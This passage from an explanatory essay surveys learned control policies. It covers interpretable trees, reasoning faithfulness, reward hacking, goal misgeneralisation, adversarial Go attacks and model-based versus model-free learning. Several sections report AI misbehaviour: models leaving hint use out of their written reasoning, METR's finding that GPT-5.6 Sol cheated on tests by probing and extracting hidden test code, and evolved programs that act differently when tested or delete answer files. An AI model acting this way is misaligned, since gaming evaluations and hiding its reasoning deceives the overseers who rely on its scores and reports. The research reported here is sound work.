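If nobody can understand the network, an engineer can try to replace it with a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as "Is the pole leaning to the right?", that ends in an action. The obvious method is to record what the network does and fit a tree to the records. This often fails because the tree's small mistakes lead to situations that the network never encountered and the records therefore don't cover.

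VIPER, which Osbert Bastani, Yewen Pu and Armando Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018, extends an existing method for training a decision tree to imitate a neural network. In that method, the tree plays, the network supplies the action it would have taken in every situation the tree reaches, and the program fits a new tree to the enlarged set of examples. VIPER gives more weight to situations where mistakes matter more, using the difference between the network's Q-values for the best and worst actions. If the best action is worth 10 and the worst 9.9, the choice hardly matters and the example gets a weight of 0.1. If the worst action is worth 2, the weight is 8.

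The trees performed no worse than the networks on the three tasks that Bastani and colleagues emphasised: a version of the Atari game Pong, a simpler game based on it, and balancing a pole on a cart. The researchers could also prove things about the trees that would be very hard to prove about a network, such as that the tree for the simpler game never loses. But the Pong tree received a few numbers, such as the position of the ball, instead of the picture on the screen, so people had already done the work of picking out what mattered in the picture. Although a computer can easily check the Pong tree, it had several hundred nodes, which is too many for a person to take in.

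The tree can match the network's score while making different decisions. VIPER is designed to give little weight to situations where the choice barely matters, so the two may disagree in many of them without affecting the score. The tree is then a good policy in its own right, but an explanation of it may not apply to the network. Checking whether it does would require measuring how often the two agree, including in unusual situations. Even perfect agreement about actions would reveal little about how the network computes them.

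Daniel Hein, Steffen Udluft and Thomas Runkler (2018) used genetic programming to evolve short equations that turn the state into an action. Their method is model-based, because it tests each equation in a simulator learned from recorded data. For comparison, they also evolved equations to imitate a network that already worked well. On three benchmarks (a car that has to get up a hill, a pole on a cart, and a simulated industrial plant), the equations selected for their own results did better than the imitations. This makes sense, because a short equation can't match the network everywhere, and one that is close on average may still be wrong when the pole starts to fall.

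In 2025, Sascha Marton and colleagues published SYMPOL, which trains decision trees directly with a policy-gradient method, so no information is lost in copying a trained network into a tree. They report better results than other tree-based methods. The same year, Hector Kohler and colleagues converted trained networks into several kinds of small program and found that more readable policies don't always perform worse. No single kind of program gave the best compromise between readability and performance on every task.

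On small control problems, people can often get a readable policy with little or no loss of performance. But the best way to get one may be to search for it directly, in which case the network contributes less or nothing. None of this has been done for a game like chess, where a decision tree small enough to read would presumably play terribly.

### The written reasoning of language models

Language models trained by reinforcement learning write out their reasoning before they answer. Reading it seems an easier way to understand what they have found, but training like DeepSeek-R1-Zero's did not reward the model for describing accurately how it reached the answer. The reward depended on the final answer and the format.

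In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested whether models' accounts of their reasoning mention what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, and a faithful account of its reasoning should mention that. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful accounts were on average longer than the faithful ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

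With more reinforcement learning, Claude mentioned hints more often at first, but the rate then levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set. In another experiment, the researchers trained models in settings where a hint gave away a wrong answer that earned the reward. The models learned to use the hint more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases.

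The test can establish only so much, because these hints were so easy to use that a model could take the professor's advice without writing anything down. Later in 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment with hints that took several steps of work to use. The models then nearly always wrote out that work. Written reasoning seems much more reliable when the model needs it to get the answer than when it could have answered without it.

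*Monitoring Monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) measured how well a monitor can predict facts about a model's behaviour from its reasoning, and found most leading models of the time fairly but not perfectly predictable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale studied didn't make monitoring much harder. Predicting a model's behaviour is a lower standard than explaining it. A monitor may be able to tell from the reasoning that a model is about to cheat on a test, even if the reasoning leaves out why the model chose one proof over another.

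People can sometimes learn from a model's explanation even if it doesn't describe how the model reached its answer. A valid proof, for example, is a reason to believe the theorem however the model came up with it. An unfaithful explanation is a problem when nobody can check the argument independently, because readers then have to trust that it describes what produced the answer.

### Does opacity prevent understanding?

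Philosophers disagree about whether people need to know how a network works to understand the world with its help. Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that the obstacle to understanding is a lack of evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon, which she calls *link uncertainty*, rather than opacity as such. Scientists often learn from a computer model without knowing how somebody programmed each step.

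Two of her examples show the contrast. One network recognises skin cancer from photographs. Doctors have plenty of independent evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so the network can add to their understanding. The other was supposed to detect people's sexual orientation from pictures of their faces, but nobody has good evidence that it responds to anything about faces, as opposed to hairstyles or how people photograph themselves. The two networks are about equally opaque, so the difference in what people can learn from them has to come from the evidence.

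Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied in *The Importance of Understanding Deep Learning* that whether Sullivan is right depends on what "understanding" means. They accept her claim for a weak sense of the word but think it is then rather uninformative. They argue that if understanding means being able to explain why something happens, people need to know more about how the network works. A doctor using the skin cancer network might learn that a mole's appearance is enough for a diagnosis, but not which features matter or why.

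AlphaZero is a useful case, though neither paper is about it. It has almost no link uncertainty, because its developers gave it the exact rules of chess and anyone can test its moves by playing them. People still couldn't say what two puzzles for the same concept had in common. This suggests that Räz and Beisbart are right about explanation, and that a lack of evidence linking the model to the world isn't the only obstacle. But removing the opacity isn't enough either, since researchers who worked out much of how the Sokoban agent operates learned little about Sokoban itself.

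Eamon Duede (2023) argues that opacity matters much less if scientists use a network only to get ideas and justify the results in some other way. In a 2021 study, mathematicians working with DeepMind trained a network to predict one property of knots from a list of others. It predicted surprisingly well, so they measured how much each input affected its output and found that only three had a large effect. They guessed a formula from these three, found that their first version was false, corrected it, and proved a theorem. Nobody had to trust the network or know how it worked, because the proof doesn't depend on it. This is what Krenn and colleagues mean by a resource of inspiration, but it requires an independent check as good as a proof, which many sciences don't have.

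In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that scientists who rely on AI may believe they understand more than they do. One source of this is the *illusion of explanatory depth*. Psychologists have found that people think they know how a zip or a lock works until someone asks them to explain it step by step, and that people can feel they understand something because an explanation is available from someone else. Messeri and Crockett also think scientists may come to favour the questions that AI tools can handle and mistake those for all the questions there are.

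They extrapolate mainly from research on how people think in general, not from measurements of scientists who use AI, so it's hard to say how common the problem is. But several of the methods above seem likely to cause it. A short decision tree looks like an explanation of the network it was copied from, and a page of fluent reasoning looks like the cause of the answer that follows. Asking people for predictions is an easy safeguard. Schut and colleagues did roughly this with their grandmasters, who still missed about half of the new puzzles.

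## How do systems found by trial and error fail?

A search doesn't distinguish what a system should rely on from what happened to be true at the time, such as the room temperature, a gap in the test program or the position of a coin. The system may stop working when one of these details changes, or it may never have done what its designers wanted.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, ran into the first of these problems when he evolved a circuit on a real chip instead of in a simulator (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). The chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset at any time. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, which a string of 1,800 bits could describe completely. He wanted the circuit to tell a 1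 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other.

A designer would normally time the incoming wave with a clock, or filter it with a resistor and a capacitor, but Thompson supplied neither. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while a cycle of the tones lasts roughly 100,000 times as long, and many people thought the task was impossible.

The genetic algorithm began with 50 random strings. For each string, the computer configured the chip and played it five half-second bursts of each tone in random order. The score was the difference between the average output voltage during one tone and the average during the other. Giving credit for partial success in this way was essential, because earlier experiments that recorded only whether the output was above or below a threshold had failed. Thompson also had to calibrate the score so that a circuit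 that passed its input straight to its output got zero. Without this correction, such circuits scored slightly above zero because of quirks in the measurement, and the search got stuck on them.

The best circuit in the first generation put out a constant 5 volts whatever its input. By generation 220, the best one mostly copied its input. After about 4,100 generations, Thompson could see no errors on the oscilloscope. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

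Thompson then tried to find out which cells mattered. A program picked a cell, fixed its output at 0 or 1, and left it fixed if the circuit still worked as well as before. This left only 32 of the 100 cells unfixed. Some of them had no connected path to the output, so according to the circuit diagram they couldn't affect it. Yet when Thompson fixed the output of one of these unconnected cells, the circuit worked much worse. He suggested that they acted through the shared power wiring or through electromagnetic coupling with their neighbours. Researchers who studied the circuit later concluded that these cells finely adjust the delays of nearby signals, but they couldn't say what physical effect the circuit uses to keep time.

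The chip had stayed within 5°C of about 31°C during evolution, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. When Thompson heated the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C, the output flickered during one of the tones. When he loaded the circuit into a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit also did worse on a different chip of the same type.

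These losses are fairly small, but a manufacturer needs a design that works on every chip it sells. Engineers keep a circuit from depending on stray coupling between neighbours by splitting it into parts, limiting how the parts can interact, and usually adding a clock. These rules also exclude most of the designs that evolution could explore, including this one, which Thompson thought used much less silicon than a human designer would need.

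As a different remedy, he proposed running each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on how well it did on all of them. To set this up, an engineer has to know what will vary in use, but not how the circuit works.

### Loopholes in the evaluator

Reward hacking can make a system fail even when nothing changes, because the score never measured what people wanted. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs, robots and virtual creatures. They picked the best stories from 90 submissions, so the collection doesn't show how often reward hacking happens. But they think the most common surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they actually selected for.

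Petr Krcah tried to breed simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, and some of the winners were tall towers that didn't move. He then scored them by the greatest height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which produced creatures with a heavy head on a long thin pole. They kicked off, fell head first, and swung the foot of the pole high into the air. Their scores were nearly ten times better, so anyone who saw only the scores would have thought they were superb jumpers.

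Both scores measure something that normally happens in a jump. Krcah knew, as anyone does, that jumping means getting the whole body off the ground, but hadn't put this into the formula. A score based on the creature's lowest point at each moment would probably have ruled out both tricks.

The same thing can happen with ordinary software. GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code and keeping versions that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list has no numbers out of order. Sorting also requires the output to contain the same numbers as the input, and a test for that would have rejected the program.

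In another GenProg experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files. Because of how the researchers had written the comparison, that program and all the others then got perfect scores. The researchers found out why only by looking at the programs.

Some loopholes are in the simulator. Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft as they landed on a carrier, using a score that penalised large forces on the plane and pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force too large for the computer to store, so the value rolled over to zero, which the evaluator recorded as a perfectly gentle landing. Feldt became suspicious because he knew roughly how hard the problem was, though that knowledge wouldn't have been enough to design the controller.

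Searches often find loopholes because they are easier to reach than real solutions. A tower, for example, is simpler to evolve than a pair of legs. Lehman and colleagues also point out that evaluators tend to leave out what experts know but don't state. When Marc Schoenauer used evolution to infer underground rock layers from the echoes of explosions, he scored candidates by a standard geological criterion. The winners were chaotic piles of angular rocks, which no geologist would have taken seriously but none would have thought to rule out in advance.

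Researchers closed most of these gaps after noticing them, and several of the searches then produced what people wanted. Some gaps take several attempts to close, as experience with the AI critic that checks AlphaEvolve's experiments for known loopholes has also shown. When William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their energy model, but gave up on the collaboration after the search broke another physical law.

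### A language model that cheats on tests

In June 2026, the evaluation organisation METR tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI language model, on a set of software tasks. This is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, that the model completes in half of its attempts. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it doesn't measure how long the model can keep running.

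METR (2026) counted it as cheating when the model raised its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any public model it had tested in the same set-up. The estimate depended almost entirely on what the evaluators did with these attempts:

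| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Leaving the attempts out doesn't solve the problem either, because METR then had no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors, but based this on other test results from OpenAI and the general trend. METR adds that the prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate isn't purely a property of the model.

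This differs from the GenProg case because METR was testing the model, not training it. The evolved sorting program resulted from one flawed test, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol apparently already had a general tendency to look for loopholes and applied it to tasks somebody else had written. Training that rewards passing tests is an obvious possible cause, but METR's results don't establish where the tendency came from.

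The cheating was fairly easy to see, which METR found somewhat reassuring. OpenAI had monitored the model's use inside the company and shared incidents with METR. It had also not trained against the model's written reasoning, since doing so might have taught the model to conceal its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if a future model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A confidentiality agreement gave OpenAI the right to review and approve the post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

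An older story from Lehman and colleagues shows that selection can produce this kind of evasion without any intention to deceive. Charles Ofria was studying small self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed constant for a while, then rose, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. When Ofria made the test inputs random, the programs evolved to only sometimes do the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed the test and then copied themselves faster outside it. He eventually solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent while the programs ran normally.

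### How many levels are enough?

A system can also fail because its training covered too few cases. Until the late 2010s, researchers commonly tested a game-playing agent on the same levels it had trained on, so they couldn't tell how well it would play new ones. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun to measure this. The player starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and gets a reward for reaching a coin on the far right. A computer can generate unlimited levels.

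Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 game levels and then tested them on new levels of the same kind. Every agent trained for 256 million steps. If an agent did better on familiar levels than on new ones, it had *overfitted*, meaning that it had learned details of the training levels that were no use elsewhere. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels overfitted substantially, and those trained on 16,000 still did noticeably better on familiar levels. The agents that did best on new levels had trained on an unlimited supply and met about 2 million different levels.

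People rarely need thousands of levels to learn how a platform game works, but they already know a lot that helps, such as that gaps are dangerous and that things with teeth are usually enemies. An agent that starts with random weights has to learn all of this from the levels. If it trains on only a few hundred, it can apparently earn much of the reward by memorising what to do in each.

Cobbe and colleagues reduced the gap without adding levels. A larger network with a different design did better on new levels, and so did an agent that saw coloured rectangles pasted over random parts of the screen, since it couldn't rely on any one part of the picture. Random actions during training helped more than any of the standard techniques they borrowed from image recognition, presumably because the random actions kept the agent from replaying a memorised sequence. Combining several of these techniques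 gave only a small further gain.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

An agent can pass the test on new levels and still have learned the wrong thing. In CoinRun, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so an agent that has learned to get the coin behaves the same as one that has learned to go right. Testing on new levels of the same kind can't show which of the two an agent has learned.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still dodged enemies and jumped over obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. It differs from reward hacking because the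 reward was correct. The agents got no reward for running past the coin, whereas the empty list got full marks.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often, and more random placement helped further. Suppose the coin is worth 10 points and an agent plays 1,000 levels, 20 of them with the coin placed randomly. An agent that always gets the coin earns 10,000 points. One that always runs to the end earns at least 9,800, since it gets the coin in the other 980 levels. The difference is small, but it allows training to favor agents that get the coin.

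They found the same problem in other games:

- A mouse trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else.
- A mouse trained to find a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had settled whether colour or shape mattered.
- An agent got a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

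The key example shows how a useful step can become a goal. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every one was nearly always worthwhile, and the agent picked up keys sooner and more often than it opened chests.

It can be hard to tell which wrong goal an agent has learned. An agent that runs to the end of a CoinRun level may have learned to go right, or to go to the wall at the end. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent went through it in all 114 cases. But its value estimate, which a separate part of the network learned during training, was highest just before the wall, so the two parts had learned different substitutes for the coin.

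Better knowledge of the environment wouldn't necessarily fix this. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that an agent that plans with a more accurate model of its world will also pursue a wrong goal more competently, so the world models that some agents learn don't necessarily make them safer. It would have helped if somebody had noticed that the coin never moved, but that's easy only because the game has one coin. In a complicated environment, many things correlate with the reward, and nobody has a list of them.

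### Atari games made easier

An agent's failure on a changed game may only mean that the new version is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, avoided this problem by making Atari games easier, or at least no harder. They edited each game's memory while it ran. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars, and in Kangaroo they removed the monkeys and coconuts.

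They then compared agents with people on one altered version of each of 15 games. The people, recruited online, practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes as a test, and then played the altered version. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original. People did better on the altered version of 13 games. IMPALA coped best of the learning methods that work directly from the screen, but it still lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

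An agent can play Pong very well for the wrong reason. The computer opponent moves its paddle up or down to follow the ball, so the paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height, and agents learn to use it. When researchers made the opponent stand still while the ball was travelling towards the agent, the agent's performance dropped, even though the ball was as visible as before and a person would hardly notice the change.

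This also shows that an explanation can fit an importance map and still be wrong. These maps highlight the parts of the screen that affect an agent's decision, and in Pong they mark the ball and both paddles. Someone looking at such a map would naturally conclude that the agent watches the ball. But a motionless opponent affects the agent's play, which it shouldn't if that explanation were right.

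The paper's title claims more than the results can support. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 alterations because most agents did badly on them while people could be expected to cope. The results show that such failures occur in many games, but 10 out of 15 is not an estimate of how often an arbitrary simplification would cause one. IMPALA still scored above the human level on average across a larger set of altered games. Each agent had also seen only one version of its game, while the people had a lifetime of experience with moving objects and changing rules.

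### Opponents who look for weaknesses

Changes in a game or a room don't target a system's weaknesses, but an opponent can search for the situations it handles worst. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the superhuman Go program that other researchers used to judge professional moves. Their program won nearly all its games against KataGo but was weak enough for human amateurs to beat.

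In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program's main trick was to let KataGo surround a small group, so that KataGo's own stones formed a large ring, and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't react to the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned the trick from the program's games and used it to beat top Go programs without a computer's help.

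A person who understands why groups of stones live or die can see that the ring is in danger, even if they've never seen one. KataGo had played millions of games against itself, but strong players rarely build such rings, so it had little chance to learn about them. Self-play gives a program much less practice against opponents who play strangely than against opponents like itself.

To defend the program, researchers added ring positions to its training, trained it repeatedly against newly trained attackers, and replaced its network with one of a different design. These defences worked well against the original attack. But new attackers trained against each defended program still won most of their games, sometimes with variations on the ring. So the defences repaired particular weaknesses without giving the program whatever general idea people use to avoid them.

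KataGo still beats the professionals who would never fall for the ring in normal play, so human theory isn't better at Go overall. Greater overall strength may be worth such a weakness in a board game, but less so if the system guards something valuable, because an attacker has to find only one weakness.

### Varied training and randomised simulators

Defenders of trial and error can fairly reply that most of these failures come from training that varied too little. Training on more levels reduced overfitting in CoinRun, and moving a few coins did much to correct the agents' goal. Thompson similarly proposed varying the chips and temperatures.

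Roboticists use this idea a lot because they often train a policy in a simulator and then run it on a real machine. The simulator is never exactly right. Suppose it gives a surface a friction of 0.5 when the real value is 0.7. A policy trained only at 0.5 may depend on that value, as Thompson's circuit depended on its chip. In *domain randomisation*, the engineers draw a new value for every run, say between 0.3 and 1. Only a policy that can cope with the whole range will score well, so the engineers can prepare it for the real surface without knowing the exact friction, as long as the range includes it.

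In 2018, OpenAI tested the effect of varied training on a robot hand that had to turn a block to a series of requested positions. The team trained two policies in simulation, one with random variation in things like friction, weight and sensor noise, and one without it. On the real hand, the first typically achieved 13 positions in a row before it failed, while the second typically achieved none. Adding the variation required no theory of how hands manipulate blocks.

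The technique depends on somebody thinking of what might change. The agents of Langosco and colleagues trained on levels with varied layouts, obstacles and enemies, but this did not help them learn the right goal, because nobody had varied the coin's position. Blüml and colleagues similarly describe domain randomisation as only a partial defence against shortcuts like the one in Pong. Variation also does little for events that stay rare in training. Under the theorem on world models, even a very capable agent may never learn about such events.

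So varied training requires engineers to know what can vary, which is usually easier to learn than how to do the task. An engineer who can't explain how to turn a block can still list how blocks differ. That list is more likely to be complete for a block in a laboratory than for a car in a city.

### When the theory is wrong

Systems that people design from theory also fail, often for a similar reason. The engineers of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State used the best theory of suspension bridges available, which allowed them to make the deck unusually slender. They treated the wind as a steady sideways push. In 1940, four months after the bridge opened, a wind of about 64 km/h made the deck twist back and forth until it collapsed. The theory left out how a moving deck and the air around it can reinforce each other's motion.

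An engineer who relies on a theory can overlook an assumption as easily as Krcah overlooked the towers. But once engineers knew what the theory had left out, they could correct it and check the designs of other bridges, including those that hadn't been built. When an attacker beats a Go program, its developers can add the losing positions to the training, but this doesn't give them a principle for finding the next weakness.

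To find out whether learned or designed systems cope better with change, researchers have to expose both to the same change. Blüml and colleagues did part of this. Some of their agents worked from a list of the objects on the screen, with their positions, colours and sizes, instead of the raw screen, so people had supplied some knowledge of how games are organised. Changes of colour hardly affected these agents. One type, which turned the list into a readable decision tree, lost less than 30% of its performance on 9 of the 15 games. All of them still did much worse on most games where the researchers had altered the play itself. But these agents also learned by trial and error, so the study compares systems with more and less built-in knowledge rather than learned systems with designed ones.

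Yunlong Song and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2023 with racing drones. The designed system used the physics of flight to calculate the fastest path through a series of gates, then used a controller to keep the drone on that path. The learned system was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning in a simulator, with a reward for progress through the gates and random variation in the physics. The learned system did better when both were subject to effects that the designers' model had left out. Song and colleagues attributed this partly to the randomised training and partly to the reward. The designed system had to follow a path that might no longer be possible, whereas the network could take any route through the gates.

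This is good evidence that systems designed from theory are not always more robust. But it comes from one task, with a clear goal and errors in the physics that the engineers could roughly anticipate. Theory also helped both systems, since the network trained in a simulator that contained the same laws of flight the designed system used to plan its path.

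## When should one choose a model-free or evolutionary method?

Model-free learning and evolutionary search both get their information from trials, so the first thing to consider is how easily one can run many trials. A computer can play thousands of games of backgammon in an hour, but a drone that flies into a gate needs repairs. A model of the environment can reduce the number of trials needed, and researchers have calculated the reduction for a few simple problems.

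### Two ways to heat a greenhouse

Researchers often compare methods on the *linear quadratic regulator*, a problem in which a controller has to hold a system close to a target. Take a greenhouse, and let x be the number of degrees by which it is too warm. Every hour the controller chooses a heater setting u, where a negative number means cooling. The temperature then changes as follows:

next x = a × x + b × u + random disturbance

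The problem is linear because the equation only multiplies x and u by constants and adds the results. It is quadratic because the goal is to minimise the sum of the squares of x plus, in most versions, a penalty on u².

Suppose a is 0.9, so that 90% of any deviation remains an hour later, and b is 0.5. If there is no penalty for heating, the best rule is u = −(a/b)x = −1.8x. When the greenhouse is 10 degrees too cold, this rule sets the heater to 18. Without heating, the greenhouse would still be 9 degrees too cold an hour later, and the heater adds those 9 degrees. If u² were penalized as heavily as x², the best rule would be gentler, about u = −0.62x.

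An engineer who doesn't know a and b can estimate them. Without disturbances, two measurements would be enough. If the greenhouse starts 10 degrees too warm with the heater off and ends up 9 degrees too warm, a is 0.9. If it starts 10 degrees too warm with the heater at 4 and ends up 11 degrees too warm, b is 0.5. With disturbances, the engineer needs more measurements and picks the a and b that fit them best. The engineer can then calculate the rule from a and b.

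The model-free method never estimates a or b. The controller starts with a rule u = Kx, perhaps with K = 0, and adds a small random nudge to each setting. If extra heating in cold hours tends to precede lower costs, the controller makes K more negative. This policy-gradient method works, but it needs many runs, because the cost that follows a nudge also reflects the disturbances and all the later nudges. The engineer with a model learns from every hourly reading, because each one shows directly how the temperature responded.

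### How many trials a model saves

Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, compared these two methods on larger systems, with n variables to hold steady and d controls, by how much worse than the best possible controller each would be after N runs of T steps. For policy gradients, this gap depends on the *baseline*, a quantity that the program subtracts from the measured cost to reduce noise. The table leaves out constant factors, and its last column is for a system with ten variables, three controls and runs of 100 steps.

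| Method | Excess cost after N runs | Runs needed, compared with the model |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated model | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, almost no baseline | at least T²dn³/N | 1,000,000 |
| Policy gradient, value baseline | at least Tdn²/N | 1,000 |
| Policy gradient, advantage baseline | at least d²n/N | 3 |

The figures in the last column are rough, because the missing constants may differ. The greenhouse has one variable and one control, so only the factors of T remain, and with the advantage baseline even those disappear. But the last two rows make the model-free method look better than it is, because Tu and Recht assumed that the program already knew the exact baseline, which in practice depends on the unknown dynamics.

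The proof holds for large N and for a special case in which control is free and the controller can cancel the deviation at every step. In this case, no method can improve on nd/N by more than a constant factor. The proof also assumes that the linear model is exactly right, which is rarely true of a real machine. It does not contradict practitioners' rule of thumb that model-free methods need more samples but often do better in the end, because errors in a model lead to bad decisions.

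Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Model-based RL in Contextual Decision Processes*, found a much larger gap. They constructed a family of H-step problems in which the best total reward is at most 1. The number of runs a model-based learner needs grows only polynomially with H. Any model-free learner with far fewer than 2ᴴ runs (2ᴴ is over a billion when H is 30) will, on at least one of the problems, have at least a one in three chance of ending up more than 0.5 below the best total.

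Sun and colleagues' definition of "model-free" explains the result. Under it, the learner sees a situation only through the values that a fixed set of candidate policies or value functions assign to it, and these values can hide the details that would identify the environment. The model-based learner also has the advantage of knowing in advance which variables affect each other, and in problems of this type each variable depends on only a few others. Ten variables with four values each have over a million combinations, but if each variable depends on just one other, 160 probabilities describe what an action does at a given step. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that the model-based learner's set of possible models has to include the true one, which is a stronger assumption than model-free methods usually need.

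Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018) proved in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* that, in problems small enough for a table, Q-learning can be almost as efficient as the best model-based methods if it explores systematically. In the simpler of their two versions, the agent adds a bonus to its estimate for each action. The bonus shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action, so after 100 tries it is a tenth of what it was after one. With a more elaborate bonus and long enough training, the total reward lost during learning is about √H times the minimum possible, where H is the number of steps in each run. For runs of 25 steps, that is a factor of about five.

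A Q-learning agent's losses depend heavily on how it explores. If it explores only by occasionally picking a random action, its losses can grow exponentially with the length of a run. With two actions and runs of 40 steps, they can reach the order of 2²⁰, or about a million. So a model reduces the number of trials most when it can use known structure, such as linearity or a short list of influences. Where there is no such structure and a table can hold all the agent's value estimates, better exploration may help more than a model.

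### Learned models in practice

In most applications, a model-based agent isn't given an accurate model and has to learn one as it acts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) introduced DreamerV3, an agent of this kind that uses three neural networks. One learns to predict the outcomes of actions, another estimates how good those outcomes are, and the third is the policy, which chooses the actions. The policy trains on 16-step sequences predicted by the first network. In the real environment, it acts without planning ahead.

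In *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (*Nature*, 2025), Hafner and colleagues ran DreamerV3 on more than 150 tasks with the same settings, and report that it beat methods that specialists had tuned for particular kinds of task. It was also the first to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft without human examples. Its policy network learns by a policy-gradient method, so one could equally describe DreamerV3 as a model-free learner that practises inside a learned model.

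In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented Dreamer 4, an agent that obtained diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from a fixed set of recorded play, without practising in the real game. Experienced people need about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. Training without real practice would be valuable in robotics, where it is often unsafe to run a half-trained policy and somebody has to reset the scene after every attempt.

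Elsewhere, model-based methods have often struggled to beat good model-free ones, as Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. The usual explanation is that small errors build up when a model predicts many steps ahead, but planning can fail even with a perfect model. For example, if one of ten actions leads forward at each step and the other nine end in a state with no reward, a planner that tries 1,000 random sequences has a 63% chance of finding the way through three steps. For ten steps, its chance is about one in ten million.

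Chang and colleagues also tested this in practice with MR.Q, a model-free method that learns to predict the next state only because doing so helps it represent the current one. When they added planning based on these predictions, performance fell, even though the predictions were about as accurate as those of TD-MPC2, a similar method that benefits a lot from planning. The planner tended to pick actions outside the agent's training experience, for which its value estimates were too optimistic. Using the lowest of several estimates largely corrected this, and the resulting method outperformed leading model-free and model-based methods across more than 50 tasks.

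A purely model-free method can also perform nearly as well as a model-based one. The method in *D2 Actor Critic* (2025) came within 5% of the performance of the model-based TD-MPC2 on 8 of 12 simulated control tasks with the same number of steps, and took considerably less computing time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) still concludes that model-based methods are better when interaction is scarce or expensive. That's a sensible default, but a team with a fast simulator has much less reason to follow it.

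### Drone racing

Drone racing is probably the best case for model-free learning in the physical world. In *Champion-level Drone Racing using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Elia Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a system that flies a small drone through a series of gates using only its own camera and motion sensors. Swift won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its fastest race was about half a second quicker than the best human one.

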